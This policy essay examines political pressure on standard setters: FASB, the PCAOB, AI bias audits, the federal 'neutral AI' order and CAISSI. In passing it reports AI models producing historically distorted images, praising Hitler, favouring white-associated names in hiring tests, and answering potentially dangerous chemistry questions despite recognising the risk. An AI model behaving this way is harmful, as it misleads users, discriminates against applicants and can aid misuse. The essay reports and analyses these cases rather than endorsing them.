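NewsGuard's lawyer told Friedrich that the company had already stopped issuing reports on misinformation in domestic advertising and now covers only the foreign kind.

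## Accounting standard setters

NewsGuard lost customers even though it had good legal arguments. The Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB), by contrast, has faced hostile votes in both houses of Congress and still writes American accounting rules, although it gave way to political pressure in 1994 and 2009.

### Why companies must follow a private board's rules

Accounting rules determine, for example, when a company may count a sale as revenue and how it must value a building. Investors can compare two companies' profits only if both follow the same rules. Federal law gives the SEC the power to write these rules, but since 1973 it has relied on FASB to write most of them. In a policy statement, the SEC (2003) recognized FASB's standards as "generally accepted", so public companies must follow them unless the SEC directs otherwise.

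To be recognized, the standard setter must be a private body, and most of its trustees must have no recent ties to accounting firms. FASB's trustees run the Financial Accounting Foundation and appoint the board's members, usually for five-year terms. The SEC expects to give its views on candidates, but the trustees make the choice. The SEC can overrule a FASB standard but says it has rarely done so.

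The SEC can withdraw recognition from its accounting standard setter, much as the Secretary of Education can from accreditors. But the SEC has only one standard setter, and if it withdrew recognition it would have to find another or write the rules itself.

### The 1993 proposal and the Senate vote

A stock option gives an employee the right to buy the company's shares later at a fixed price. Under a rule from 1972, a company that set this price at the current market price usually recorded no expense. But the options had value, since employees accepted them in place of salary. In 1993 FASB proposed that companies estimate the value of options when they granted them and record it as an expense.

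Technology companies, which paid many employees with stock options, objected that FASB's proposal would wipe out much of their reported profit and make it harder to raise money. Senator Joe Lieberman, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced a bill to stop it. He conceded that FASB's approach "may be defensible" as accounting theory, but called it unnecessary and disruptive from the standpoint of jobs and competitiveness (McCormick, *S.1175 to overturn FASB's stock option ruling*, 1993). By November he was calling FASB's process a sham and asking the SEC to end the project (Office of Senator Joe Lieberman, *Senator Lieberman Calls For SEC Action On Stock Options*, 1993).

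Opponents reasonably objected that formulas designed for traded options tend to overstate the value of employee options, which employees can't sell and often lose when they leave. But FASB could adjust the formula, and even a rough estimate was better than zero, which was certainly wrong. The argument about jobs was weaker, because Congress could subsidize stock options through the tax code without letting companies leave a cost out of their accounts.

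On May 3, 1994, the Senate voted 94 to 2 for a statement on protecting accounting principles (ProPublica, *Senate Vote 97*), which said that Congress should not impair FASB's objectivity by legislating accounting rules. It then voted 88 to 9 to tell FASB not to change the treatment of stock options as it had proposed (ProPublica, *Senate Vote 98*). All 43 Republicans who voted and 45 Democrats were in favor, and the nine opponents were Democrats.

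Neither vote had legal force, but FASB was running out of allies. That autumn Lieberman introduced another bill, which would have required the SEC to approve every new FASB standard. Arthur Levitt, the SEC's chairman, urged FASB to back down, which he later called his biggest mistake at the SEC. In December 1994 FASB dropped the requirement. Its final standard, from October 1995, encouraged companies to count options as an expense but let them disclose the cost in a footnote instead, which nearly all of them did.

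### Enron, compulsory fees and the 2004 rule

Enron collapsed in December 2001, and the telecommunications company WorldCom followed in 2002. Stock options had given executives at both companies a strong reason to push up the share price, though they had not caused either fraud. After the scandals, few politicians wanted to defend accounting that made companies look better than they were. President George W. Bush signed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act on July 30, 2002.

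Until then FASB had depended on selling publications and on contributions, many of them from companies and accounting firms that had to follow its rules. Section 109 of the Act replaced the contributions with a compulsory fee on public companies, based on their market value. In 2024, 8,706 companies paid $42.9 million, or about $4,900 each on average, according to the trade publication CFO Dive. A company cannot withhold the fee because it dislikes a standard, and a similar levy could pay for AI auditors. The international accounting board still relies on voluntary contributions from governments and companies, and Bloomberg Law's *SEC Chair Threatens Global Companies' Accounting Flexibility* reports fears that this gives donors influence over its standards.

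FASB again proposed mandatory expensing of stock options in March 2004. The technology industry went back to Congress, where the House considered the Stock Option Accounting Reform Act. IAS Plus' *US House overwhelmingly approves stock options legislation* (2004) explains that the bill would have limited the requirement to a company's top five officers, delayed it by at least a year for an economic study, and excluded share-price volatility from the valuation.

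The clause on volatility sounds minor, but it would have cut the expense roughly in half in an ordinary case. Suppose that a company's shares trade at $50 and it grants options on 1,000 shares at that price. It expects employees to use them after six years, the interest rate is 4%, the share price has a volatility of 40% a year, and the company pays no dividends. The Black–Scholes formula, a standard way to value options, gives these results:

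| Treatment | Total expense |
|---|---|
| Old rule | $0 |
| FASB's proposal | about $22,600 |
| House bill, one of the top five officers | about $10,700 |
| House bill, any other employee | $0 |

An option is valuable mainly because its holder gains if the share price rises sharply and doesn't have to exercise the option if it falls. Setting volatility to zero removes that advantage and leaves only the benefit of paying the $50 six years later.

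On July 20, 2004, the House passed the bill 312 to 111. According to ProPublica's *House Vote 397*, 197 Republicans and 115 Democrats voted for it, while 22 Republicans and 88 Democrats voted against it. Supporters said that fast-growing companies needed options to attract ordinary employees as well as executives. An opponent quoted in *House Floor Debate on July 20, 2004* (2004) accused the House of "sanctifying phony accounting" only two years after Enron.

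This time FASB had powerful supporters. Alan Greenspan, chairman of the Federal Reserve, supported mandatory expensing, according to the Southeast Missourian's *House votes to block stock options change*. Richard Shelby, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, opposed political interference in accounting rules and stalled the bill, as CRN's *Tech Lobbyists Applaud Stock Option Vote* reports. Several hundred companies had also begun to expense options voluntarily, starting with a few large ones such as Coca-Cola in 2002, which made it harder to argue that expensing was ruinous. The Senate never voted on the bill, and FASB issued its final rule in December 2004. American companies have had to count options as an expense ever since.

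### The change to fair-value rules in 2009

FASB was less steadfast in the financial crisis. Its fair-value rules required banks to report many securities at roughly what they would sell for. By early 2009 few mortgage securities were selling, and those that did went for very low prices. Banks said these prices exaggerated their losses and could force healthy institutions to raise capital or sell assets. Many investors replied that the losses were real and that banks were trying to hide them.

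At a House subcommittee hearing on March 12, 2009, members of both parties told FASB's chairman, Robert Herz, to change the rules quickly or Congress would do it. FASB published proposals within a week, allowed about two weeks for comments, and approved the changes on April 2, three weeks after the hearing.

The changes gave banks more room to use their own estimates when markets were inactive. They also kept some losses out of reported earnings. Suppose a bank had paid $100 for a bond that now traded at $60, but expected to lose only $10 from borrowers failing to pay. Under the old rule, a lasting decline would have reduced its earnings by the full $40. Under the new rule, a bank that did not expect to sell the bond subtracted only $10 from earnings and reported the other $30 separately.

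There was a respectable case for the changes. In December 2008 an SEC study had rejected suspending fair-value accounting but recommended better guidance for inactive markets, and FASB might have made similar changes on its own. But it would not normally have allowed so little time for comment on rules that affected most of the country's banks. Its compulsory funding, by then more than six years old, did not slow it down.

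### The tax disclosure rider

The next serious threat to FASB involved that funding. In 2023 FASB issued a standard requiring companies to disclose more about their income taxes, including which countries or states received at least 5% of the total paid. Fifteen House Republicans had urged it not to, arguing that foreign competitors would learn too much about American companies' operations and tax strategies. *House GOP Calls for IRS, SEC Funding Cuts* (Flook and Leddy, 2026) reports that investors supported the standard and the business lobby disliked it.

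In July 2025 House Republicans added a provision to a spending bill that would have barred the SEC from approving FASB's annual budget unless FASB withdrew its tax disclosure standard, according to Bloomberg Government's *GOP Targets Accounting Board Funds Over Tax Disclosure Rules* (2025). Companies, not taxpayers, pay the fee that funds FASB, but the SEC reviews that fee every year, and Congress controls what SEC staff may work on. The law that protected FASB from companies had therefore given Congress a new way to threaten it.

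FASB kept the standard. Its chairman, Richard Jones, told reporters that it was "out, it's issued, it's effective", according to CFO Dive. House and Senate negotiators removed the rider from the final law, and the House committee left it out of the following year's bill in April 2026. By then companies had begun publishing the new figures, so a rider would have had less effect.

### The board that inspects auditors

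The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) has had a much harder time. Congress created it in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act after Arthur Andersen approved Enron's misleading accounts. It inspects accounting firms' audits of public companies, writes auditing standards and punishes violations. Like FASB, it is legally a private body funded mostly by compulsory fees, but the SEC chooses its members.

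The Supreme Court ruled in 2010 that the SEC may remove members of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) at will. Since then, replacing the board when political control of the SEC changes has become customary, according to founding member Daniel Goelzer in *PCAOB Welcomes New Chair, Board Members Amid Historic Pay Cuts* (Ho, 2026). Both parties have done it. In 2021 the SEC under President Biden removed the chairman appointed by the previous SEC, and the new chair, Erica Williams, brought more enforcement cases and introduced stricter standards.

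Accounting firms resented this, but the PCAOB had reasons to be strict. Its inspectors found significant deficiencies in about 46% of the audits they reviewed in 2023. (They deliberately pick riskier audits, so the figure for all audits is probably lower.)

In April 2025, House Republicans proposed abolishing the PCAOB and giving its work to the SEC. The House Financial Services Committee approved the plan by 30 to 22 on party lines, according to CFO Dive, and on May 22 the full House passed the budget package containing it by a single vote. Supporters wanted to cut waste and duplication. Opponents doubted that the SEC could take over the inspections without a drop in quality, since it had set aside at most $100 million for them, about a quarter of the PCAOB's budget. The SEC would also have had to renegotiate dozens of inspection agreements with other countries, including China.

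The plan failed because the Senate parliamentarian ruled on June 19 that it did not qualify for the special budget process that lets a bill pass with a simple majority (Flook, 2025, *PCAOB Elimination Plan Flies Into ‘Byrd Rule’ Wall in Senate*). It would have needed 60 votes, which Republicans did not have.

The SEC then remade the board without a new law. SEC chairman Paul Atkins pushed Williams out in July 2025. In January 2026 the SEC named a new board chairman, Demetrios Logothetis, a retired partner of the accounting firm Ernst & Young, and three other new members. Two sitting members had to leave before their terms ended, according to *SEC Names New PCAOB Chairman and Board Members, Marking Leadership Shift* (Ho, 2026).

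The PCAOB's budget was no better protected than its members. The SEC's *Order Approving Public Company Accounting Oversight Board Budget* (2026) describes how the SEC gives guidance before the PCAOB drafts a budget, comments on the draft, and then decides whether to approve the final version. The 2026 budget fell by 9.4% to $362.1 million. The chair's pay fell by 52% from $672,676, a cut that is easy to defend given the original salary. Goelzer worries more about cuts to senior staff pay, which could drive out the people who do much of the daily work.

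In June 2026 the PCAOB proposed rescinding some of its 2024 rules on quality control, including one that required the largest audit firms to have an outside expert evaluate their quality control systems, according to Law360's *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*. *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices* (Cohn, 2026) reports that in August the board planned to close its Office of the Investor Advocate. The board itself survives, and in November it approved a five-year plan and a $350 million budget for 2027, which still needed the SEC's approval, according to *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027* (Umesh, 2026).

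### Why FASB survived

Compulsory fees protect a standard setter from the companies that pay them, but do much less to protect it from the government. They therefore don't fully explain why FASB gave in before it had them and held firm afterward. The main threats in 1994 came from Congress and the SEC, not from companies refusing to contribute, and FASB gave in again in 2009, when its funding was secure. The PCAOB is also funded under the same section of the same Act.

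Investors who need comparable accounts probably mattered more. They needed them just as much in 1994, but after they lost heavily on Enron and WorldCom, politicians found their complaints hard to ignore. In 2003 Apple's shareholders voted to ask the company to expense its stock options. Investors also supported the tax disclosures that survived in 2025. They are less effective when the other side can plausibly say that the banking system is at stake, as it did in 2009. They also have trouble stopping gradual changes. The CFA Institute, an association of investment professionals, opposed the PCAOB's abolition, but it is harder to rally investors against new board members or a smaller budget.

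It also helped that stock options were not much of a partisan issue. Technical criteria did not stop 88 senators from joining the attack, but neither party had promised its voters that it would defeat FASB, so a Republican like Shelby could defend the board with little political risk. This explanation also has limits, since audit inspections are about as technical as option accounting, and the House committee still split on party lines over the PCAOB.

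The PCAOB's experience suggests that opponents of a standard setter are much more likely to succeed if they don't need a new law. The SEC can replace the PCAOB's members and shrink its budget whenever it likes. A FASB standard takes effect unless the SEC or Congress stops it, so in 2004 a large majority in the House was not enough to block one. In 1994 Congress didn't need to pass anything, because the SEC's chairman had stopped supporting FASB.

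FASB's trustees still choose its leaders. In August 2026 they named Hillary Salo as its next chair, starting in July 2027 (Cohn, 2026, *Hillary Salo named next FASB chair*). But FASB depends on recognition by the SEC, which may itself have become more political. *For Crucial Federal Agencies, the Veneer of Independence is Stripped Away* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that in late June 2026 the Supreme Court overturned nearly a century of precedent limiting the president's power over independent agencies. A president who wanted a FASB standard withdrawn could now put more pressure on the SEC to overrule it.

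## Bias audits and the federal demand for neutral AI

FASB could defend its rule on stock options partly because the issue had not become partisan. Criteria for judging AI became partisan much sooner. Democratic legislators in New York City and Colorado passed laws to keep software from disadvantaging people by race or sex. The Trump administration regards some of these efforts as political bias that developers should remove. Each side calls its own criterion neutral, but neither can reliably check who meets it.

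### How a bias audit works

A bias audit compares how an AI system treats different groups of people. Suppose a hospital uses software to screen applications for a nursing job, and it advances 50 of 100 women and 32 of 100 men to an interview. The selection rates are 50% and 32%, and dividing the lower by the higher gives an "impact ratio" of 0.64.

Since 1978 federal agencies have used a rule of thumb that a ratio below four-fifths, or 0.8, suggests possible discrimination. The hospital's software fails this test. Here the ratio is the criterion and four-fifths is the threshold, a convention that works badly when there are few applicants. If ten women and ten men had applied and the software had advanced five women and three men, it would have failed, but advancing one more man would have been enough to pass.

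A low ratio also doesn't show what caused it. The software may have learned from managers who preferred women, or more of the women may have been good candidates. When the ratio is low, the next question under American employment law is whether the employer can justify the test as relevant to the job. An audit that only calculates the ratio doesn't address that question.

### Why fairness measures conflict

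Now suppose that 50 of the women and 20 of the men would do the job well, perhaps because more of the women had worked in hospitals before. The software is equally good at judging both groups:

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 |
| Would do the job well | 50 | 20 |
| Advanced by the software | 50 | 32 |
| Share of good candidates advanced | 80% | 80% |
| Share of other candidates advanced | 20% | 20% |
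| Share of those advanced who would do well | 80% | 50% |

The software makes mistakes at the same rate for women and men, which meets one sensible definition of fairness. It fails a second definition, that women and men should be selected at equal rates, and a third, that the women and men it advances should be equally likely to do well. Of the candidates it advances, 80% of the women would do well but only half of the men.

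Fixing one of these problems makes another worse. The hospital could raise the impact ratio to four-fifths by advancing eight more men, but at most four of them would do the job well, because the software has already picked 16 of the 20 men who would. If the hospital instead set a higher bar for men, the men it advanced would be better candidates, but the impact ratio would fall further.

In 2016 Jon Kleinberg and two colleagues, and separately Alexandra Chouldechova, proved that this conflict arises whenever groups differ in the share of members who meet the target and the predictions are imperfect. No method can then equalize both the error rates and the reliability of the verdicts across groups. Both papers discussed COMPAS, software that American courts used to estimate whether a defendant would commit another crime. ProPublica had correctly reported that COMPAS gave a higher-risk label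 to 44.9% of Black defendants who did not reoffend, compared with 23.5% of white ones. The developer replied, also correctly, that a given score meant about the same chance of reoffending for both groups.

Mathematics cannot settle which measure to prefer. Someone who thinks that men lack hospital experience because people discouraged them from nursing may care most about selection rates, while someone who thinks the hospital owes patients the best nurses, whoever they are, will care more about accuracy. An auditor who picks a measure takes a position in this disagreement, even if the arithmetic is correct.

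### Local Law 144

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, was the first law anywhere to require published bias audits of commercial software, according to *Null Compliance* (2024). The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)* explains that employers may use an automated hiring tool only if the tool has had a bias audit within the past year. Employers must also publish information about the audit and notify candidates. An independent auditor must calculate impact ratios by sex and by race or ethnicity, but need not calculate them by age or disability.

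The law sets no threshold for the impact ratio, so an employer whose tool scores 0.3 can keep using it after publishing the figure, although the figure might help someone sue under ordinary discrimination law. This spared the city from deciding how much disparity is too much, but it also gave employers with bad results a good reason not to publish them. They could easily avoid publishing, because the law covers only tools that heavily influence a decision, and employers judge for themselves whether theirs do.

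*Null Compliance* reports that student investigators checked 391 employers and found audit reports from 18 and notices to candidates from 13. Nobody could say how many of the rest were breaking the law, because an outsider can't distinguish an employer that ignores the law from one that has no tool the law covers.

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller called New York City's enforcement of Local Law 144 "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The Comptroller's staff reviewed 32 companies and found 17 possible violations where the city had found one, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). The city relied mainly on complaints, although rejected applicants seldom know that software screened them. It has promised to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations, according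 to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. The law is still in force, and its problem so far has been neglect rather than partisan attack.

### Colorado's AI Act

Colorado's 2024 law was much broader. It covered AI used for important decisions in areas such as hiring, lending, housing and health care. Developers and companies using their systems had to take reasonable care to prevent "algorithmic discrimination", and the companies using the systems also had to assess each one's impact every year. These assessments relied on the methods of a bias audit, but companies could do them without an outside auditor. Governor Jared Polis, a Democrat, publicly expressed reservations when he signed the law and asked legislators to improve it before it took effect. They later postponed its start date from February to June 30, 2026.

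In April 2026 Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block Colorado's AI law. The Justice Department moved to join the case on April 24, its first intervention against a state's AI regulations, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). The department argued that the law violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection by compelling developers to discriminate, because they would have to adjust their systems by race and sex to avoid unequal results. It also argued that the law let developers discriminate in order to promote diversity (Cooper, Weaver and colleagues, *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*, 2026).

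The second argument was stronger. Colorado had exempted systems that a company used to increase diversity or make up for past discrimination, and that exemption is difficult to defend after the Supreme Court's 2023 ruling against race-conscious admissions. The first argument, that Colorado's concern with unintended disparities was unconstitutional, was weaker because it might also apply to part of federal civil rights law. Since 1971, federal law has restricted job requirements that exclude one group without a good reason.

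Colorado gave up the law before any court had ruled on these arguments. Its attorney general said that the state would not enforce the original act while a replacement was pending, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler. On May 14 Polis signed the replacement, SB 26-189, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, so the 2024 act never took effect, as Morrison Foerster (2026) notes. The new law drops the impact assessments, according to Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026), and the duty to prevent discrimination, according to DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026). It keeps duties of transparency and documentation, and some consumer rights, where automated tools "materially influence" important decisions, in the words of Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). Ordinary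 discrimination law still applies to those decisions, so companies are relieved only of the specific duty to look for discrimination in advance.

The Justice Department was not solely responsible for this. Industry had complained about the cost from the beginning, and a bipartisan committee recommended the changes. The replacement passed with broad support from both parties, and the Democratic senator who had sponsored the original called it "pretty aggressive", according to CBS News (2026). The lawsuit probably affected the timing, and may have made it harder to keep a milder form of the duty to prevent discrimination.

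### The "woke AI" order

*Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), an order President Trump signed on July 23, sets out the opposing criterion. It allows agencies to buy only large language models that follow two "Unbiased AI Principles". The first, truth-seeking, requires models to be accurate and to acknowledge uncertainty. The second, ideological neutrality, requires models to be "neutral, nonpartisan tools" that do not slant their answers toward "ideological dogmas". It also bars developers from deliberately building partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

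The order cites real failures. One AI model, evidently Google's Gemini, had changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and America's founders in its pictures, and Google apologized in 2024. A government can reasonably want historical accuracy from software it buys. But the only dogma the order names is diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), and all its examples come from one side. It does not mention that xAI's model Grok had praised Hitler on X two weeks earlier, after xAI told it not to avoid politically incorrect claims.

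The order's definition of DEI is also very broad. It includes suppressing facts about race or sex, which almost nobody defends, and "incorporation of concepts" such as unconscious bias and systemic racism. Whether unconscious bias affects hiring is partly an empirical question, and a model that avoided the concept could not answer it truthfully. A developer might reasonably read the order as covering only manipulation, but an anxious one might train its model to avoid the subject.

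### Who judges compliance

The order leaves each agency to judge compliance. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), the Office of Management and Budget's guidance on applying the order, requires agencies to request a vendor's acceptable use policy, a summary of the model's training and test results, user guides, and a way for users to report biased answers. An agency that wants more can ask for the instructions the developer gives the model, the results of the vendor's own bias tests, and any changes made to comply with another government's regulations. Agencies must write the important requirements into contracts. A vendor that fails to comply and does not fix the problem can lose the contract and have to pay for removing its model.

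The guidance gives outside auditors no role, and Hickok (2026), writing for Lawfare, criticizes it for letting vendors evaluate themselves. Self-evaluation is a serious weakness if the aim is to catch biased models. But a developer worried about political interference may prefer it to an official test, because an agency that accepts the usual documents has little opportunity to impose its own opinions. The budget office also omitted the reference to DEI when it restated the neutrality principle, which made its version more even-handed than the president's.

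The guidance expires in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it, and agencies have so far applied it differently. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the government, first proposed a contract clause that repeated the principles at length, including the line about DEI, according to Venable's *GSA Proposes New Contract Clause Focused on the Government Use of AI* (2026). Will (2026) reports in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* that Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies that objected to a revised draft.

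The final clause, which became mandatory on October 19, 2026, drops most of this language. It requires contractors to make "reasonable efforts" to prioritize accuracy and objectivity. But the government still reserves the right to test models for "unsolicited ideological content", a term that a lawyer for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, said she could not define (Will (2026), in *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause*). Vendors can't know whether they comply until an official decides what the term means, which is the same problem colleges have with "intellectual diversity".

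The day after GSA's clause became mandatory, the Pentagon gave its buyers templates for putting the principles into contracts. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) reports that its units may adapt the language to each purchase. The same model could therefore meet the Navy's requirements but not the Army's.

### Edits to the federal risk framework

The administration also wants to change a standard that people outside the government use. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) is a voluntary guide, but companies build their policies around it, and Colorado's original law gave some legal protection to those that followed it. Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 told the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to remove references to "misinformation, Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion, and climate change", in the text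 that AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) reproduces. (The plan also had the government's own AI testing center check Chinese models for Communist Party talking points.)

The instruction would remove less than it seems to. CSET, a technology policy center at Georgetown University, notes that the framework does not specifically mention misinformation, although a 2024 supplement on generative AI does. The framework calls for companies to prioritize diversity, equity and inclusion in the workforce that manages AI risks, which someone could reasonably call a political value in a technical document. But it also lists fairness, "with harmful bias managed", among the features of trustworthy AI. The plan does not call for NIST to delete that, so an auditor who uses the framework could still calculate impact ratios.

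NIST had not finished the revision by August 2026. The 2023 text was still on its website, under a notice that a new version was in progress. NIST wrote the framework over several rounds of workshops and public comments, but the White House ordered changes to it in one sentence. That precedent may matter more than the edits, because a later administration could put the words back, or add others, in the same way.

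### The order against state AI laws

On December 11, 2025, the day the budget office issued its guidance, Trump signed another order that attacked state AI laws and singled out Colorado's. He argued that a ban on algorithmic discrimination "may even force AI models to produce false results", according to Colorado Politics' *Trump targets Colorado AI law with executive order* (2025). An executive order can't cancel a state law, so this one relies on a task force to sue states and on restrictions on federal money, as Holland & Knight (2025) explains. The Justice Department moved against Colorado four months later.

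The charge about false results is sometimes correct. If the hospital's software had to advance as many men as women, it would have to rate some men as more promising than the evidence suggests. But the charge holds only if the software's predictions were accurate before the adjustment. Amazon abandoned an experimental hiring tool that had learned to mark down résumés containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain". Correcting a model like that makes its results more accurate. Neither an impact ratio nor a general rule against adjusting outputs can distinguish the two cases.

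### How researchers measure political bias

Early studies gave language models questionnaires such as the Political Compass Test and usually placed them on the left. In 2024, Paul Röttger and colleagues showed that models gave substantially different answers when they could reply in their own words instead of having to choose from set options. Questionnaire results are therefore weak evidence of how a model behaves with real users. Newer studies use more realistic requests, but researchers disagree about what to look for.

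Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall (2025) had about 10,000 Americans compare answers by 24 models to 30 political questions. On 18 of the questions, both Democrats and Republicans saw nearly all the models' answers as leaning left. People thought OpenAI's models leaned the most and Google's the least. When the researchers told the models to be neutral, people noticed less slant.

Anthropic (2025) tested models for unequal political treatment by writing 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics, such as one request for an essay in favor of a Democratic policy and another for the Republican equivalent. A model passed a pair if its two replies were similar in depth, quality and willingness to help. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, GPT-5 89% and Meta's Llama 4 66%. One of Anthropic's own models graded the replies, although a check with GPT-5 as the grader gave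 similar results.

OpenAI (2025) wrote about 500 questions on 100 topics, with wording that ranged from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. It scored the models' answers for faults such as expressing personal opinions, inflaming the user's views or covering only one side. The models did well on neutral wording but worse on charged wording, especially when it was liberal. From a sample of real conversations, OpenAI estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's answers showed political bias.

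These findings could all be true. A model could pass Anthropic's test by writing equally good essays for both parties and still lean left when answering an open question. OpenAI calculated its tiny percentage from all conversations, including those about recipes and computer code. Röttger and colleagues (2025) used 2.49 million prompts to test how models help people write about 212 political issues. They found that different companies' models had similar biases. On the issues they compared with voters' views, the models were closer to Democratic voters than Republican ones. Anthropic's pairs might not detect this kind of slant.

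Meta announced in April 2025 that Llama 4 gave strongly slanted answers about as rarely as Grok, but Anthropic's test put Llama 30 points behind Grok. Each company chose the topics, scoring and grader for its own test. Newer models have since replaced all of these, so the scores are out of date, but results from different tests are still hard to compare. The budget office's guidance gives paired prompts as an example of a bias test but doesn't require them, so a vendor can choose whichever method makes its model look best.

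None of these methods deals well with questions on which one party is closer to the facts. If a model correctly says that vaccines don't cause autism, or that nuclear power is very safe, people who disagree may think it is biased. Mosleh and colleagues similarly found that unequal numbers of penalties for misinformation did not prove bias. An auditor would have to check the model's accuracy separately, and someone would have to decide which questions have a correct answer.

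### Two claims to neutrality

Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that AI must reflect "truth and objectivity, not top down ideological bias", according to Nextgov's *White House unveils AI action plan targeting regulation and ‘ideological bias’* (2025). On this view, a neutral system applies the same rule to every person or request and reports what it finds, even if the results differ between groups. A developer who adjusts the results to serve a social goal, even with good intentions, introduces bias.

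Supporters of the state laws reply that a system trained on the records of an unequal society will repeat its inequalities, so leaving it alone is not neutral either. In *E.O. Ignores that U.S. Constitution Preserves States’ Role as First Responder*, a lawyer at the National Consumer Law Center warns of "digital redlining", a term that refers to the old practice of refusing loans in Black neighborhoods. An article published by Brookings, a think tank, argues that Trump's orders are what politicize AI and asks what a ban on "ideological dogmas" means in practice.

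Supporters of bias audits and the administration are each right that the other's standard is not neutral. Equal selection rates require a view about why groups differ, and the federal principle favors one side while the president's order uses one party's ideas as its only example of dogma. Both sides also use evidence inconsistently. The administration objects when Colorado treats unequal results as a sign of racial bias, but many complaints about left-wing AI also rest on unequal results. Some supporters of bias audits are just as quick to dismiss a measured political slant.

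People who want equal treatment and people who want equal results might agree on paired tests. An auditor can send a hiring tool two résumés that are identical except for the name, one more common among Black Americans and the other more common among white Americans. Kyra Wilson and Aylin Caliskan (2024) ran a test of this kind on language models and found that the models favored the white-associated names in 85% of cases. That result should bother both sides. Paired tests would not satisfy everyone, though, since a tool could pass and still reject most applicants from one group for reasons unrelated to their names.

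### When two governments want different things

Bias audit rules and the federal order conflict directly less often than one would expect from the political argument over them. New York City's Local Law 144 covers hiring tools, while Trump's order covers language models that federal agencies buy. A company that sold the same résumé screener to a New York bank and a federal agency could comply with both, because the city requires only that someone measure the disparity in the tool's results and publish it.

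The conflict arises when the company adjusts its product. Colorado's original duty would have encouraged a developer to raise a low impact ratio. A federal agency could ask about that change, since its guidance covers modifications made for other governments, and could then judge it to be ideological manipulation. The developer might sell two versions, which is expensive but sometimes practical. If one government requires what the other forbids in the same product, only a court or a legislature can resolve the conflict. A valid federal statute would override state law, but a condition in a federal contract normally would not.

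An auditor in this position should avoid certifying that a product is "unbiased". It can report the impact ratio, the error rates for each group, the results of paired tests, and what the developer changed and why, and then apply each government's threshold separately. The report would be less convenient than a single certificate, but officials in Denver and Washington could both use it without accepting each other's values.

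The auditor may still be tempted to drop whichever measure the current administration dislikes, as several accreditors did with their diversity standards before anyone had withdrawn their recognition. Its audits would then not meet the needs of clients in places that require the measure. Other auditors might specialize in one side's criteria, and developers would hire whichever auditor suited the customer. Each party would then have auditors it trusted, and the other party would ignore their reports.

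## The US government's AI testing center

The federal government also tests AI models, through the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), a small office in NIST, the Commerce Department's standards agency. In 2026 CAISSI lost two directors in three months. White House officials reportedly told it to stop publishing its evaluations and later took steps to control it more closely. Nobody has shown that the officials changed any of its findings.

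### Why private auditors depend on it

CAISSI has few powers. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, it writes guidelines for measuring the security of AI systems, makes voluntary agreements with developers and private evaluators, and leads unclassified tests for dangers such as cyberattacks and chemical weapons. Private auditors can use these methods, and a draft federal bill, the Great American AI Act, would have the center license and oversee them, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. If the bill passed, whoever controlled CAISSI could influence every licensed auditor.

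Scale AI, a company that builds tests for AI models, worked with the center to develop, for example, DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could serve good or bad purposes. Scale published the results in October 2026. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that the government chose chemistry as the subject. Scale tested roughly 30 models, which generally got about half the questions right. The models usually answered even when they recognized that a question might be dangerous. Scale withholds the test data so that developers can't train their models on it, which is sensible but means outsiders have to trust that the questions are good.

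CAISSI also drafts guidance that any auditor could use. In November 2026 it asked for comments on how to measure "uplift", meaning how much more a person can do with an AI model than without one (NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026)). An auditor that follows federal guidance has a good answer to critics who say it made up its own criteria. But if a future administration put its political preferences into the guidance, auditors that followed it would spread those preferences.

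### From safety institute to "super intelligence"

The Commerce Department founded the center as the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, on President Biden's instructions. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), complaining that people had used "censorship and regulations" under the guise of national security. This was a poor description of the institute, which relied on voluntary agreements and could not regulate or censor anyone. Lutnick may have been thinking partly of NIST's guidance on generative AI from the same period, which did discuss misinformation.

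The renaming changed less than many people expected. According to MeriTalk, the department said the center would still look for vulnerabilities in American and foreign systems. The center later published evaluations of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Its current name comes from an order President Trump signed on September 29, 2026, telling the executive branch to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" (Commerce Department's *Super Intelligence*).

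A more serious problem is that the center both compares American models with Chinese ones and promotes American interests. Its official duties include ensuring "U.S. dominance of international SI standards" and guarding American technology against burdensome foreign regulation. A private auditor that promoted one of the companies it tested would have an obvious conflict of interest.

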